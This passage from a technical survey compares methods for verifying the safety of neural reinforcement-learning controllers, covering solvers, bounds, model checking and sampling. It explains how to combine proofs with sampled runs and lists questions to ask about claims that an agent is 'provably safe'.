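Without a shared benchmark, a comparison has to rely on what each method requires and on the tests published for it. The computing requirements below come from different problems and computers, so they indicate only the order of magnitude.

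| Method | Model needed | Policy | Horizon | Verdict | Reported cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer programming (Akintunde and colleagues, Hosseini and colleagues) | piecewise-linear rule | ReLU, with or without memory | fixed, sometimes unlimited | proof or failing run | seconds to hours for up to 10 steps | runs out of time |
| Linear bounds (Everett and colleagues) | linear or polynomial rule, bounded noise | feed-forward | fixed | proof or undecided | 0.02 to 25 seconds | boxes too large to prove a true property |
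| Taylor models and related tools | nonlinear equations | feed-forward | fixed, often about 50 decisions | proof or undecided | up to hours for each piece of the starting set | error builds up, or too many pieces |
| Probabilistic model checking (Carr and colleagues) | all transition probabilities | any, once its memory is finite | fixed or unlimited | probability | over two hours for 160,000 states | too many states |
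| Probabilistic abstraction (Bacci and Parker) | known rule, random actions | feed-forward | 6 to 20 steps | upper bound on failure probability | half an hour to three hours | bound far above the true risk |
| Neural certificates (Badings and colleagues) | equations and noise distribution | feed-forward | unlimited | lower bound on success probability | minutes for two variables | training finds no valid certificate |
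| Counting failed runs | none | any | fixed | bound on violation rate, with a confidence level | 3,000 clean runs for a bound of 0.1% | wrong distribution, or rare failures missed |
| Search for failures (Uesato and colleagues) | none | any | fixed | failing run or nothing | tens of runs where random testing needs thousands | finds nothing although failures exist |
| RNN-ProVe (Marzari and Marchesini) | none, but access to states in training | recurrent | one decision | estimated share of accepted memories | under 0.1 seconds after training | counts memories that never occur |

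Two more papers belong with the probabilistic rows. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* works with any learning algorithm, as long as the next state depends only on the current state and action. A recurrent policy meets this condition only if the state includes its memory. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, group states by which conditions they satisfy and refine the groups when the result is too coarse. Their algorithm decides whether the failure probability stays below a chosen limit, and running it repeatedly gives upper and lower bounds. They report useful bounds on problems where translating the policy into input for a standard model checker didn't work.

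### Choosing and combining methods

The choice between model-based and sampling-based verification depends mostly on which parts of the environment have a trustworthy model.

1. Write down the property, the starting set and the horizon. Check that a deliberately bad policy fails the property.
2. Search for failing runs in a simulator, using targeted methods as well as random starts. One confirmed failure settles the question at far less cost than a proof, and the team can then retrain the agent and start again.
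3. Identify the parts of the system whose behaviour a written rule describes within a known error. The motion of a vehicle often qualifies, but the output of its camera rarely does.
4. Prove the property for those parts, with the model's error included as a disturbance. If the verifier can't decide some starting states, split them further or set them aside.
5. Sample runs from the starting states and conditions that the proof doesn't cover, and bound the violation rate there.

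Teams working with several interacting agents may find fewer existing tools for step 2. The review *Testing Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) found that testing research focuses on single agents.

The form of the model narrows the choice in step 4. Mixed-integer programming suits a recurrent ReLU policy in a piecewise-linear environment, and linear bounds suit a linear system with many variables. Equations with sines or cosines need Taylor models or another nonlinear method. If a rare failure is acceptable and its probability matters, a model checker can handle a finite environment, and a neural certificate a continuous one with two or three variables.

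Verification can combine the two methods by proving safety for some starting states and sampling runs from the rest. If the proof covers a fraction q of the starts that occur in use, and sampling shows that the violation rate among the others is at most p, the overall violation rate is at most (1 − q)p. For example, if the proof covers 90 per cent of starts and 3,000 runs sampled from the rest contain no violations, the overall rate is at most 0.01 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Sampling alone would need about 30,000 runs without a violation to give the same bound.

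In the running example, verifying first reduces the sampling needed to find a failure. The property from the previous section, that x is below 0.2495 after two steps, fails only for starts from 0.998 to 1. Suppose a verifier proves the property for all starts up to 0.9 and leaves the rest undecided. The failing starts make up 2 per cent of the undecided ones, so sampling 150 runs from the undecided starts gives a 95 per cent chance of finding a failure. Sampling from the whole starting set takes about 3,000 runs for the same chance.

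The two methods can also be applied to different parts of the system. A team could prove that a car stops in time whenever its distance estimate is within half a metre of the true distance, then test how often the estimate is that accurate. The test should count a run as a failure if the error ever exceeds half a metre. If none of 3,000 runs fails, the collision rate is at most 0.1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, provided that the model of the car is right. Counting individual images instead would give a much weaker bound for the run, because their errors add up and consecutive images aren't independent.

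Samples can also guide a proof without weakening it, as in Everett and colleagues' splitting scheme. In RNN-ProVe, however, recorded data determines which memory states the verification covers, so missing data can change the result.

### Questions to ask about a claim of verified safety

The examples in the earlier sections suggest several questions for anyone who reads that an agent is "verified" or "provably safe".

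- Does the result cover whole runs or single decisions? The ACAS Xu prototype became a benchmark for single decisions, and its closed loop still produced collisions.
- Could the policy have failed the test? In half of the pendulum checks by Akintunde and colleagues, no sequence of pushes could have broken the property.
- Does the proof describe the system in use, or a rounded version, an extracted controller or an approximation of the equations?
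- Who measured the model's error, and in which states?
- What is a percentage a share of? Runs, starting states and volumes of hidden states give different numbers for the same policy.
- Did the samples come from the distribution that matters in use, and did the team fix the number of tests in advance?
- Do the reported times include training classifiers or certificates, and did the comparison run the competing methods themselves?
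- What happened to the undecided cases? If a tool proved 95 per cent of the starting set and ran out of time on the rest, the failures may all be in the rest.
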